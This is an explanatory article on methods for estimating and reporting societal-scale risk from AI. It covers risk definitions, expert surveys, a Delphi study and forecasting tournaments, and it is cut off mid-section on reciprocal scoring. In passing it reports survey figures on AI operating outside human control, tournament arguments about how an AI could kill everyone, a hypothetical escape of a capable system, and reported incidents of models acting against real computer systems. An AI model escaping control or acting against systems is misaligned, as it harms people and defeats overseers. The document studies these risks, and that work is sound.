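# How the risk that AI poses to whole societies is estimated and reported

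## What is being assessed, and what goes into an assessment

University researchers, forecasters, AI companies and governments estimate how likely artificial intelligence is to harm a whole society, or all of humanity, and how bad the harm would be. Their methods come from older fields such as nuclear engineering, insurance and the study of pandemics and asteroid impacts. Analysts in those fields can often count past accidents or near misses, but there are no past AI catastrophes to count. In 2023, hundreds of AI scientists and the heads of leading AI companies signed a statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Published probabilities for such outcomes differ by factors of ten, a hundred or more, partly because people disagree about AI and partly because they have answered different questions under the same name.

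### Risk as a list of scenarios

A common starting point is the definition that Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, drew up with nuclear power largely in mind. A risk analysis, on their account, answers three questions: what can happen, how likely it is, and how bad the consequences would be. Each scenario yields a triplet of a description *s*, a probability *p* and a measure of damage *x*, and the risk is the whole set:

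R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N

An analyst can sort the scenarios from mildest to worst and add up their probabilities, starting from the worst. This produces a curve that shows, for each level of damage, the chance of at least that much. Kaplan and Garrick treat this curve as the risk. They object to the familiar formula "probability times consequence", which would equate, say, a one-in-10,000 chance of losing 8 billion people with the certain loss of 800,000.

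A published figure such as "3% by 2100" is one point on a curve that shows the probability someone assigns to each level of harm or worse. The threshold of harm identifies the point. The curve cannot rise as the harm increases, so someone who gives 5% to an event with at least 1 million deaths cannot consistently give 6% to one with at least 800 million.

No list of scenarios is complete, as critics of a 1975 American reactor safety study complained. Kaplan and Garrick responded by adding a category for all the scenarios nobody has thought of and giving it a probability like any other. The main evidence for estimating that probability is that no such scenario has happened so far.

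### The choices that fix what an estimate means

Two recent projects define three thresholds of harm. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people forecast several dangers to humanity. Hadshar and the institute report that participants estimated the chance of AI causing a catastrophe, defined as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and the chance of it causing extinction, defined to include any fall in the world population below 5,000. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) uses a much lower threshold for catastrophe. It reports a Delphi study, a survey in several anonymous rounds in which experts see one another's answers and reasons and may revise their own. The 272 experts judged 24 kinds of AI risk, and "catastrophic" meant more than 1 million deaths,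 more than $100 billion in financial loss, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation.

| Threshold | Deaths it requires | Precedents |
|---|---|---|
| Over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion of loss, or comparable intangible harm (Saeri and colleagues) | About 0.012% of humanity, or none if the loss is financial or intangible | Several within living memory |
| Over 10% of humanity dead within five years (2022 tournament) | About 800 million | Perhaps none |
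| Population below 5,000 (2022 tournament) | Practically everyone | None |

A probability of 10% is a different claim in each row. Samotsvety (2024), a group of forecasters, counted four pandemics in the past hundred years that killed more than a million people: COVID-19, HIV/AIDS, the Hong Kong flu and the influenza of 1957–58. At that rate of 4% a year, the chance of at least one in any five years is 1 − 0.96⁵, or about 18%. At the lowest threshold, 10% over five years is therefore lower than the historical rate implies for pandemics alone. At the middle threshold, it would be the probability of something that may never have happened before. The Mongol conquests and the Black Death each killed about a fifth of the world's people, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, but both took decades. At the highest threshold, it would be a 10% chance that almost nobody survives.

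For the period to 2030, the median AI expert in the tournament gave a 0.35% probability to the death of a tenth of humanity and 0.02% to extinction. In the Delphi study, the highest average for any single category was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities. Saeri and colleagues point to the difference in threshold, but it may not explain the whole gap, because the studies surveyed different people three years apart.

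Their threshold also combines different kinds of harm. They first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, then raised it to $100 billion after a pilot test showed that some of the risks already cost more than $10 billion a year. They acknowledge that experts may have focused on whichever kind of harm was easiest to picture, and that a permanent authoritarian regime might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to 1 million. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) included the definition in its report on the study, but a reader who remembers only the headline would be unlikely to guess that a large financial loss counts even if nobody dies.

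"Existential catastrophe" is a broader term than extinction. The philosopher Toby Ord uses it for the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which could happen with billions of people still alive. He put the risk of existential catastrophe from AI at 10% by 2120. The tournament's superforecasters, generalists with a proven record of accurate short-term forecasts, put the risk of extinction from AI at 0.38% by 2100, and Hadshar warns against comparing the two figures directly. Specialists also differ in how they use the term. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, who led the tournament, also counts the death of a tenth of humanity as an existential catastrophe. People often give informal estimates, which they call their "P(doom)", without a definition or a date.

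The date, or time horizon, matters as much as the threshold. The superforecasters put the chance of a tenth of humanity dying because of AI at 0.01% by 2030, 0.73% by 2050 and 2.13% by 2100. If the danger were the same every year from 2022 on, 2.13% by 2100 would imply about 0.2% by 2030. Their actual figure is about twenty times lower, so they place nearly all of the danger in later decades. Dividing their long-range estimate by the number of years would greatly overstate the risk they see in the next year.

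An estimate also depends on what counts as caused by AI. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) uses a broad definition that includes events AI causes or makes worse. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023) distinguishes misuse by people who intend harm, accidents that nobody intends, and structural harm from economic and political forces, such as competition that leads companies to cut corners on safety. An estimate restricted to accidents with a superintelligent system will be lower than one that also covers terrorism and trade wars, even if the same person makes both.

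Categories of cause also overlap. In the Delphi study, an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon belongs under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks". The study's experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. Suppose each of the 18 had a chance of exactly 10%. The chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 85% (1 − 0.9¹⁸) if the risks were independent, but 10% if the catastrophes always occurred together. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for this joint probability, and MIT Sloan's account of the study repeats the researchers' warning against combining the figures.

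Finally, an estimate may assume something about the pace of progress or about policy. After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to suppose that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can cheaply replace all human labour, had arrived by 2070. The superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 was 1% with that assumption and 0.225% without it, while the experts' was 6% with it and 2% without it. The later question also omitted the cause of extinction and the figure of 5,000 survivors, so the assumption about AGI may not account for all of the rise.

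Policy assumptions change the estimates by similar amounts. When Saeri and colleagues asked their panel to imagine "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts against the risks instead of existing practice, the estimate for dangerous capabilities fell from 21.5% to 12%, and the estimate for competitive dynamics fell from 16.6% to 7%. The experts were given only a one-sentence description of these efforts, so they may have pictured quite different policies. Many estimates specify no policy. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, interpret these as assuming "business as usual", meaning that people guard against the danger about as much as they did when the estimate was made. They suspect that this assumption generally overstates the risk because it leaves out future safeguards, including any prompted by the estimate itself.

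### Randomness and ignorance

Uncertainty has two sources, randomness (aleatoric uncertainty) and ignorance (epistemic uncertainty). Someone about to toss a coin she knows is fair gives heads a 50% chance, and studying the coin further won't improve that estimate. If the coin is bent and she has never tossed it, she may also say 50%, but only because she doesn't know which side the bend favours. If each coin then comes up heads in eight of ten tosses, her estimate for the fair coin stays at 50%. Her estimate for the bent coin rises to (8 + 1)/(10 + 2), or 75%, under Bayes' theorem (the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence), if she began by treating every long-run frequency of heads as equally likely.

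Kaplan and Garrick draw uncertainty about how often a coin lands heads as a curve *p*(φ) over the possible long-run frequencies φ. The probability of heads on the next toss is the average, ∫ φ *p*(φ) dφ. A narrow spike at one half and a flat line from zero to one both average 50%, so that number alone doesn't show which curve it came from.

Ignorance also varies from person to person, so two people can judge the same risk differently even when no randomness is involved. Kaplan and Garrick describe a man in Los Angeles who had a rattlesnake in his mailbox. He would have said that putting his hand in was safe, but anyone who knew about the snake would have called it very risky.

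Most of the uncertainty about AI risk comes from a lack of knowledge. Touzet and colleagues give several reasons: the historical record is short, outside researchers often cannot examine a model's internals, and developers do not design those internals part by part. Developers train a model by adjusting billions of numbers until its output improves, so they have no blueprint from which to predict its behaviour. Laboratory tests are therefore a doubtful guide to what the model will do elsewhere.

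Beard and colleagues point out that prior beliefs have an outsized influence on an estimate when evidence is sparse. For example, if an analyst treats every yearly frequency of AI catastrophe as equally likely and then observes ten years without one, Laplace's rule of succession gives a 1 in 12 chance of catastrophe in the next year. That figure depends more on her starting assumption than on what she observed. Some analysts replace the single probability with two numbers, belief and plausibility, to show how much they don't know.

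### From inputs to a reported figure

Assessors draw on expert judgement, tests of what AI systems can do, records of past incidents, base rates (how often an event has happened in comparable cases) and causal models, such as the fault and event trees used in safety engineering. Capability tests are the easiest of these to misread. Kaplan and Garrick distinguish a hazard, such as the ocean, from the risk of crossing it, which is great in a rowing boat and small in a liner. Touzet and colleagues apply this distinction to AI, arguing that a capability score describes a source of danger and should be one input to a risk model. If a test shows that a system can help design a toxin, the assessor still needs to know how many people would try, whether they could produce and spread it, and what defenders would do.

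The usual order of work follows ISO 31000, an international standard for risk management. Koessler and Schuett describe its stages and the techniques that suit each:

1. **Identify.** Assessors imagine futures and look for the dangers in them, or start from a disaster and work back by repeatedly asking how it might occur. Existing catalogues of risks help to fill gaps.
2. **Analyse.** They study causes, consequences and likelihood, for instance by mapping causal links or running a Delphi study.
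3. **Evaluate.** They decide whether the risk is acceptable, often by comparing it with a risk threshold, a level fixed in advance above which an activity is unacceptable.

Saeri and colleagues took their 24 categories from a catalogue that condensed 1,725 documented risks. Each expert then divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. The evaluation is the weakest part of the assessment. The researchers call a 10% probability of catastrophic harm a descriptive reference level and admit that small changes to the definitions could move a category across it, yet they argue that such a probability would be intolerable under many risk-governance frameworks. That follows only if catastrophe is defined similarly in those frameworks. Kaplan and Garrick doubt that any risk is acceptable in itself, since a sensible person accepts a risk only for its benefits,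 and only if no safer option offers the same benefits.

Rowe and Beard (2018), in *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments*, observe that how precise an estimate needs to be depends on its use. An insurer needs an accurate probability, someone choosing between dangers needs only to rank them, and groups that want to act together may need only an upper bound that all of them accept. A range is often more honest than a single number, but policymakers and journalists tend to reduce it to its midpoint or take its width as a sign that the analysts know nothing. One analysis, for example, gave an annual probability of accidental nuclear war between the United States and Russia of 0.001% to 7%, with 90% confidence. Rowe and Beard think the high upper end of that range is itself a reason to pay attention.

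### How the methods compare

Beard and colleagues reviewed the methods behind published probabilities of existential hazards, from asteroids to AI. They rated each method on its rigour (how well it uses the limited evidence), how well it handles uncertainty, how accessible it is to small research groups, and how useful its results are for policy and communication.

| Method | Rigour | Uncertainty | Accessibility | Utility | Main weakness |
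|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract arguments, such as inferring humanity's remaining time from its age so far | Very low | Very low | High | Very low | Results swing with the assumptions |
| Extrapolation and simple models | Low | Low | High | Low | The same data can yield very different answers |
| Fault trees | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium | Poor at handling causes that depend on one another |
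| Bayesian networks (diagrams of linked probabilities) | High/medium | High | Low | Medium | Need a probability for every link; sensitive to prior beliefs |
| Adapted large-scale models, such as climate models | High | High | Very low | High | Few are built for extreme outcomes; only specialists can adapt them |
| One person's judgement | Low/medium | Very low | High | Low | Overconfidence; reasoning often unstated |
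| Simple opinion surveys | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | Shared biases do not cancel out |
| Surveys that weight experts by skill | Low/medium | Low | Low | Low | Nobody can test skill on unprecedented events |
| Structured elicitation, such as Delphi | High/medium | Medium | Low | Medium | Slow and demanding; experts may conform |
| Prediction markets | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | Nobody can collect a bet on extinction |

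The ratings are informal, and the three researchers mark several as less certain than the rest. In one of their examples, two teams used the same simple model to study the risk of a pandemic from laboratory work on influenza, and their probabilities differed by a factor of more than ten million. The methods that handle uncertainty best are also the hardest for a small group to use, and research on AI had kept to the easier ones. Of the 66 sources in the review, 45% relied at least partly on subjective opinion, including every source on AI.

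Beard and colleagues recommended more structured elicitation for AI in particular. They noted that no superforecasters had yet estimated the chance of human extinction, and that nobody had used a Delphi study to quantify existential risk. Superforecasters later estimated the chance of extinction in the 2022 tournament. Saeri and colleagues used the Delphi method to study AI catastrophe, at a threshold far below extinction.

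## Surveys of expert opinion

One way to estimate the risk from AI is to ask people who work on it. Since 2016, survey teams have questioned thousands of AI researchers, safety specialists and security officials, with very different results. In one survey, the median researcher gave a 5% chance of human extinction or something comparably bad. In another, 3% of researchers named existential risk as their main worry. Attendees at a meeting on existential risk gave a median estimate of 25%. Much of the difference depends on whom the organisers ask and whether they ask for a number or an answer in people's own words.

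### Asking AI researchers for a probability

AI Impacts, a research organisation in Berkeley, California, surveyed AI researchers in autumn 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports answers from 2,778 people who had published at one of six leading AI venues in the previous year. Of these, 1,321 gave a probability that future AI advances will cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. Their median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%.

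A minority of high answers can pull a mean far above the median. If nine people say 2% and one says 90%, the median is 2% and the mean is 10.8%, but neither represents a consensus. The share of respondents who put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at 10% or higher ranged from 37.8% to 51.4%, depending on the wording of the question. Most respondents (68.3%) thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, and nearly half of these optimists gave an extremely bad outcome a chance of 5% or more.

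The team tested the effect of wording by giving different versions of a question to randomly chosen groups. Adding a deadline of 100 years left the median at 5%. When the question specified that humans would be unable to control the AI, the median rose to 10%, although a disaster with one particular cause cannot be more probable than a disaster with any cause. The most likely explanation is that the wording gave people a definite picture of how things might go wrong. People also tend to answer in round numbers, so a modest shift in opinion can double a median of 5%.

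Questions about timing produced larger discrepancies. Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but they gave the automation of every occupation the same chance only by 2116. Respondents who were asked how likely the first milestone was by certain dates placed it 34 years away, while those who were asked when it would reach certain probabilities placed it 17 years away. Grace and colleagues do not know which format is more accurate, so they gave the two equal weight.

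Some researchers objected to the survey itself. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was one of about 20,000 people invited, but he declined after reading the questions. He complained in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many questions took an "existential-risk perspective". For some, respondents had to assume that machines would eventually outperform humans at everything, and he thought almost any answer to those could support an alarming conclusion. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and regretted it, because the questions did not specify how extinction would happen. Other critics pointed to the organisation's funding from backers of effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that treats AI as one of the main threats to humanity.

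Katja Grace, who co-led the survey, replied that it is important to know whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that at least one survey should ask them. She responded to the charge of bias by pointing out that she had written at length about the arguments against expecting extinction. Dietterich's complaint about assumptions does not apply to the 5% figure, because the question behind it did not tell respondents to assume that such machines would exist. He also doubted that most respondents carry out a careful risk analysis, and noted that nobody asked them to justify their predictions. That criticism does apply to the 5% figure, and Grace's reply does not rebut it.

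The figure is also old. It reflects opinions from 2023, though citations may be dated 2025 because the results appeared in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in October of that year.

### Asking what worries them most

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London (2026) avoided asking for probabilities. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, they argue that asking researchers for forecasts wrongly assumes they have privileged knowledge of the future, and hides how uncertain and varied their views are. In June and July 2024, the team instead asked researchers who had published AI papers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Of the 3,718 who wrote an answer, 3.4% named existential risk. The most common answer was malicious use (10.6%), followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and job loss (7.1%).

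The 3.4% in the London survey is the share of respondents who named existential risk as their main worry, while the 5% in the AI Impacts survey is the median probability that respondents gave to extinction, so the two results don't conflict. A researcher who gives extinction a 5% chance and mass disinformation a 90% chance may well name disinformation as her main worry. She would then match the AI Impacts median but not be counted in the London survey's 3.4%.

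Each question format distorts the results differently. People asked for a probability will give a number even if they have never thought about the matter, and the question itself supplies the topic. People asked an open question mention whatever comes to mind first, so their answers omit a danger they take seriously but rank second. O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that only 3% of researchers "prioritise" existential risks. Their data support that claim, but don't show that the other 97% think the risk negligible.

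Even the 3% depends on how the team sorted the answers. They did this by hand, using about 50 categories and placing each answer in up to three. "Existential risk" was separate from "Alignment and control" (4.0%), the worry that AI will not follow human values or stay under human control. Smaller categories covered advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified fears about safety (1.6%) and human disempowerment (1.0%), although the AI Impacts question had grouped permanent disempowerment with extinction. Together, these five categories account for at most 12% of answers, somewhat more than malicious use. The worries about how people use AI can also be merged, and they account for nearly 25%. Karanam, who did most of the sorting, acknowledges in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that judgement shaped the categories, and that the 3% figure "doesn't tell the full story" because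 a larger group worried about control.

Few of the people invited to either survey took part. The London team invited 99,516 authors and reported a response rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the questionnaire. The team analysed 4,260 responses, or 4.3% of the number invited. AI Impacts had a higher response rate, about 14%. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her invitation from AI Impacts. She suspects that such surveys attract junior people with less email to answer and people keen to be heard. She also criticised AI Impacts for leaving out the main conferences on AI ethics, whose participants might have had other priorities.

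### Why researchers disagree

Individual estimates of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI range from effectively zero, given by Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern machine learning, to 99%, given by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, looked for the beliefs behind such differences. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 responded.

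Field found two clusters of opinion. One group sees AI as a controllable tool. Its members tend to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that operators can always switch off a misbehaving system, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. The other group sees advanced AI as an agent that will develop drives towards self-preservation and control. But the clusters overlap, and although 43% of respondents agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them.

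Familiarity with safety research differed between the clusters. Field asked about "instrumental convergence", the idea that agents with very different final goals will pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as staying in operation. Of all respondents, 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name, while 21% knew it well or fairly well. (The paper's abstract wrongly gives 21% as the share who had heard of it.) He also asked about "scalable oversight", methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors. Among people who knew that concept, 15% thought we can always just turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

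Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the arguments than from disagreement with them. His evidence for this is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks are overstated is −0.23, so one accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other. Concern could also lead to knowledge, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety. The sample of 111 people also included ten safety researchers, most of them from the fellowship programme that supported the study. They were well informed and very worried, and even a group that small can strengthen the correlation.

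He also ran an experiment in which participants rated their agreement with nine statements, read either one of three warnings about advanced technology or a neutral news article, and then rated the statements again. Their ratings hardly changed. This is weak evidence that ignorance of the arguments is not the main obstacle, because the passages were brief. Some of the written comments suggest that respondents disagreed with the arguments. One did not believe that neural networks could ever produce general intelligence, and another rejected extending trend lines into the future.

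### Asking people who chose the subject

General AI researchers may have thought little about catastrophe, while specialists have thought about it a great deal, but often because they were already worried. The effect on estimates can be seen in three surveys that asked similar questions about extinction or permanent disempowerment. The first is the AI Impacts survey. The second took place in February 2026 among attendees of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the field, and 59 of them agreed to have their answers published. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes the third, for which organisers adapted the AI Impacts question for the audience of an event at Harvard University.

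| Who answered | Median | Mean | How the question differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 (Grace and colleagues) | 5% | 16.2% | No deadline |
| Summit attendees, 2026 | 25% | 34% | Before 2100; any cause, not only AI |
| Harvard audience, before the event | 40–60% | 50.5% | The word "unimpeded" added in brackets; ranges to choose from |

The Harvard audience had come to hear about the danger, and before anyone spoke, their mean estimate was three times the researchers'. Self-selection is probably only one of the reasons. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* also lists the changes to the question and more than two years of rapid progress in AI.

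The summit's organisers warned that most attendees had already concluded that these risks deserve dedicated work. One critic objected that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared a certain outlook, given them essays by prominent members of the same circle, and then polled them. An organiser agreed that the group leaned towards that outlook but thought many had answered before reading the essays. The attendees' estimates still ranged from 5% to 95%, and nine of the 59 gave 70% or more.

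The attendees also understood the question differently. One put extinction below 10% and thought permanent disempowerment much more likely. Another would not count a future as disempowerment if humans' considered preferences still had a major influence on it, even if no humans of today's kind remained. A third was thinking mainly of nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation. The median of 25% combines answers based on these different interpretations, so it cannot be used as an estimate of the risk of extinction from AI.

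The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, surveyed national security officials between April and July 2026. It invited 350 people through its professional networks, and 111 completed the survey. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *AI and the Future of National Security*, report that 87% of respondents had served in the US government, for a median of ten years. They acknowledge that the sample may contain too many people who see AI as an important policy issue. The Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligent AI until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely, supported the project.

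The median respondent gave a 33% chance that AI will operate outside human control within ten years, and the middle half of the answers ran from 15% to 75%. Only 26% of respondents gave a probability of 10% or more to an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than 10 million people before 2050, and a majority put extinction within 50 years below 1%. Someone who gives 33% to a loss of control and less than 1% to extinction must expect fewer than one loss of control in 30 to end in extinction. These respondents evidently had in mind something milder than the takeover that many safety researchers fear, and some described a gradual erosion of oversight in written comments. A headline that reported only the 33% would mislead readers about how much disaster the respondents expect.

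The think tank also asked how much catastrophic risk society should accept in exchange for the benefits of leading in AI. In the study's foreword, the think tank's chief executive and a retired general write that a majority of respondents put the risk at or above their own limit. That majority is 61% of the 56 people who gave definite answers to both questions, or about 34 of the 111 respondents. Because people chose from ranges, the 61% includes 16% whose estimate and limit fell in the same range, and some of them may have considered the risk acceptable. The other 45%, or about 25 people, gave an estimate clearly above their limit. The survey closed on 15 July 2026, just before AI companies disclosed several incidents in which their models had acted against real computer systems, so opinions may have shifted since.

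### The Delphi study of 272 experts

Saeri and colleagues surveyed specialists to get more than a single number from them. Participants needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. The team invited 826 people, found through its own database and other participants' recommendations, and 20% of them completed the survey. Others joined through professional networks or a public self-nomination form.

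The experts gave ratings and reasons in the first round, in September 2025. They received charts of the ratings and anonymous comments in October and November before revising their own ratings. Of the 272 experts, 214 took part in all three rounds. The anonymity is meant to stop people from deferring to famous colleagues, and the exchange of reasons helps separate real disagreement from misunderstanding. Each expert's previous answers were already filled in on the questionnaire to save time, which may also have made it easier to leave them unchanged.

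Experts divided their 100 percentage points twice for each risk, first for "business as usual", in which nobody takes additional measures against AI risks, and then for the scenario of pragmatic efforts. Each expert rated only the risks in his or her own field, so the number of possible raters varied from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. These are the five risks with the highest average severity:

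| Risk | Experts in the field | Chance of catastrophe by 2030, business as usual | 95% interval | With pragmatic efforts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 80 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |
| False information | 71 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | 5–10% |

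The intervals show how far the panel's average might move with a different draw of similar experts. Individual opinions varied much more widely, and the intervals do not measure whether the experts are right. Because the intervals overlap, the order of the top few risks is uncertain. Ranking the risks by chance of catastrophe alone would also change the order. The panel put that chance at about 17% for misalignment (AI that pursues goals in conflict with human ones), well above its figure for false information.

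In the pragmatic scenario, all 24 risks still had at least a 5% chance of catastrophe. The first three risks in the table stayed above 10%, as did environmental harm (12%) and inequality and unemployment (11%). The largest reductions were for risks that had started high. Saeri and colleagues note that these risks may be easier to reduce, or may have fallen more only because they started higher, and their data cannot show which.

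Everything depends on what the experts understood by "catastrophic". The severity scale covered ten kinds of harm, three of which appear here:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 | At most slight irregularities |
| Minor | Serious injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
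| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in |

A loss of $50 billion falls between the top two levels of this scale, because the team raised the top financial threshold without extending the level below it. The scale also treats $100 billion as equivalent to a million deaths, which values each life at $100,000. One example of a catastrophe in the infrastructure column is a power failure across several countries.

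The financial threshold may be the easiest to reach. One expert on discrimination wrote that it would be hard to keep the cost of biased AI systems below $20 billion a year even with pragmatic measures, which adds up to $100 billion over the five years of the forecast. Another expert on the same risk counted differently, giving 70 points to substantial harm, 30 to severe harm and none to catastrophe. Averages of such answers combine disagreement about the future with disagreement about how to use the scale. A few very high answers can also raise these averages because they are means, as in the AI Impacts survey. Saeri and colleagues report that the experts differed most over how much probability to give to catastrophe.

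The researchers acknowledge the other weaknesses. Their panelists were specialists in AI risk with no tested record of prediction, and earlier research found that specialists often give much higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than superforecasters do. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues, and rating only their own field may raise their estimates further. The researchers describe the results as summaries of "expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies".

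In one part of the study, all 272 experts saw all 24 risks, rather than only those in their own fields, and picked the three that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, with 26.8%, followed by power centralisation with 23.5%. Overreliance on AI came eighth, although specialists in that risk had ranked it only twentieth for severity. As in the London survey, asking about concern produced a different order from asking about probability, this time within a single panel.

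### Adding up overlapping risks

A reader who sees 24 separate probabilities will naturally want to know the chance of at least one catastrophe. Take the 18 highest risks at exactly 10%, as before, and add the other six at 5%. If all 24 were independent, the chance by 2030 would be

1 − 0.9¹⁸ × 0.95⁶ ≈ 0.89

or 89%. With complete overlap it would fall to that of the largest single risk, which is 10% in this simplified case and 21.5% with the study's own figure for dangerous capabilities. The published numbers are therefore compatible with anything from about one chance in five to near certainty.

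The risks could also fall between the two extremes. For example, there might be a 5% chance of an event that sets off all 24 catastrophes at once, such as the escape of a very capable system, with the risks otherwise independent. The chance of at least one catastrophe would then fall from 89% to 64%, even though each catastrophe would be as likely as before.

The expected number of catastrophic categories, by contrast, is the sum of the probabilities, 18 × 0.10 + 6 × 0.05 = 2.1, however the risks are connected. A world with at least one would have an average of 2.4 (2.1 ÷ 0.89) if the chance of any catastrophe is 89%, but 21 of the 24 if that chance is only 10%. Anyone who accepts all the individual figures must therefore believe either that some catastrophe is likely by 2030 or that any catastrophe would fall into many of the categories at once.

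A single disaster could plausibly fall under many categories, because some categories are causes of others. For example, competition between developers could lead a company to release an unsafe system, whose dangerous capabilities then help someone build a weapon. That disaster would belong to three categories. A simpler possibility is that nobody accepts all the figures. Different groups of specialists supplied them, each for its own field, and an expert who puts the probability of a catastrophe from cyberattacks at 20% may think fears about environmental harm are exaggerated.

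The number of risks above a given level also depends on how the researchers divide risks into categories. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers both national programmes for autonomous weapons and individuals who misuse ordinary AI tools. If the study had split this category into two independent, equally likely risks, each would need a probability of about 11% to give the same 21% overall. The count would then have been 19 risks out of 25 above 10%, without any change in the experts' beliefs. To learn the chance of at least one AI catastrophe, researchers would have to ask each expert for that probability directly.

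## Forecasting tournaments, panels and experiments on judgement

Survey respondents lose nothing by answering carelessly, and most never hear from anyone who disagrees with them. Forecasting tournaments try to fix both problems by paying participants for accuracy, asking for written reasons and letting people with different views argue. Since 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute has run one such tournament on threats to humanity, several experiments on how people form their estimates, and a panel that regularly answers new questions about AI.

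### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament lasted from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, most of them specialists in AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics or existential risk in general. Hadshar's summary reverses the two numbers, but it also lists AI forecasts from 88 superforecasters, so there cannot have been only 80.

Over four stages, participants made individual forecasts and then refined them in teams, which also wrote up the main arguments on each side. The organisers offered money for accurate forecasts and for explanations that helped others forecast better.

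The superforecasters' median estimates were 2.13% that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100 (more than a tenth of humanity dead within five years) and 0.38% that it would cause extinction by then. The AI experts' medians were 12% and 3%, but only 30 of them answered the first question and 29 the second. For extinction from any cause, the medians were 1% among superforecasters and 6% among experts. These are easily confused with the AI figures, and Karger himself cited them as such in his interview with 80,000 Hours.

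The superforecasters gave nuclear war a 4% chance of causing a catastrophe, which was higher than their figure for AI, and a 0.074% chance of causing extinction, which was lower. Dividing the median for extinction by the median for catastrophe suggests that they expected roughly one AI catastrophe in six to kill practically everyone, compared with about one nuclear catastrophe in 50. Despite the superforecasters' low estimates for AI, both groups gave it the largest share when the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000 or 100 new researchers among the dangers.

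Much of the disagreement in the teams' written arguments was about how an AI could kill everyone. Sceptics argued that an AI would gain little by hunting down the millions of people who live in remote places. Others replied that engineered diseases, nuclear weapons or some new technology might be enough, and that an AI would need to succeed only once. The teams also disagreed about whether people would put AI in charge of critical systems. Some thought the risk was too obvious for people to do this, while others thought the gain in efficiency would be too great to refuse.

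The experts may not be typical of their fields. Readers who discussed the full results under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* noted that about 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The experts also dropped out more often (51%, compared with 19% of the superforecasters). One reader suggested that experts willing to spend months debating existential risk with strangers are probably unusually open to unorthodox ideas.

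### Paying people to predict one another

Tournaments normally reward accuracy with a scoring rule, a formula that combines the stated probability with what happened. The Brier score, for example, is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. Someone who believes that an event has probability *p* but reports *q* can expect a score of

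p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²

This is lowest when *q* = *p*, so honesty pays. But participants in 2022 could not wait until 2100 for their prizes.

For questions about dates after 2030, the organisers therefore used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting other people's forecasts. Karger, Monrad and colleagues proposed the method in *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021). Skilled forecasters would be divided into two groups, and each would be paid according to how close their forecast was to the other group's median.

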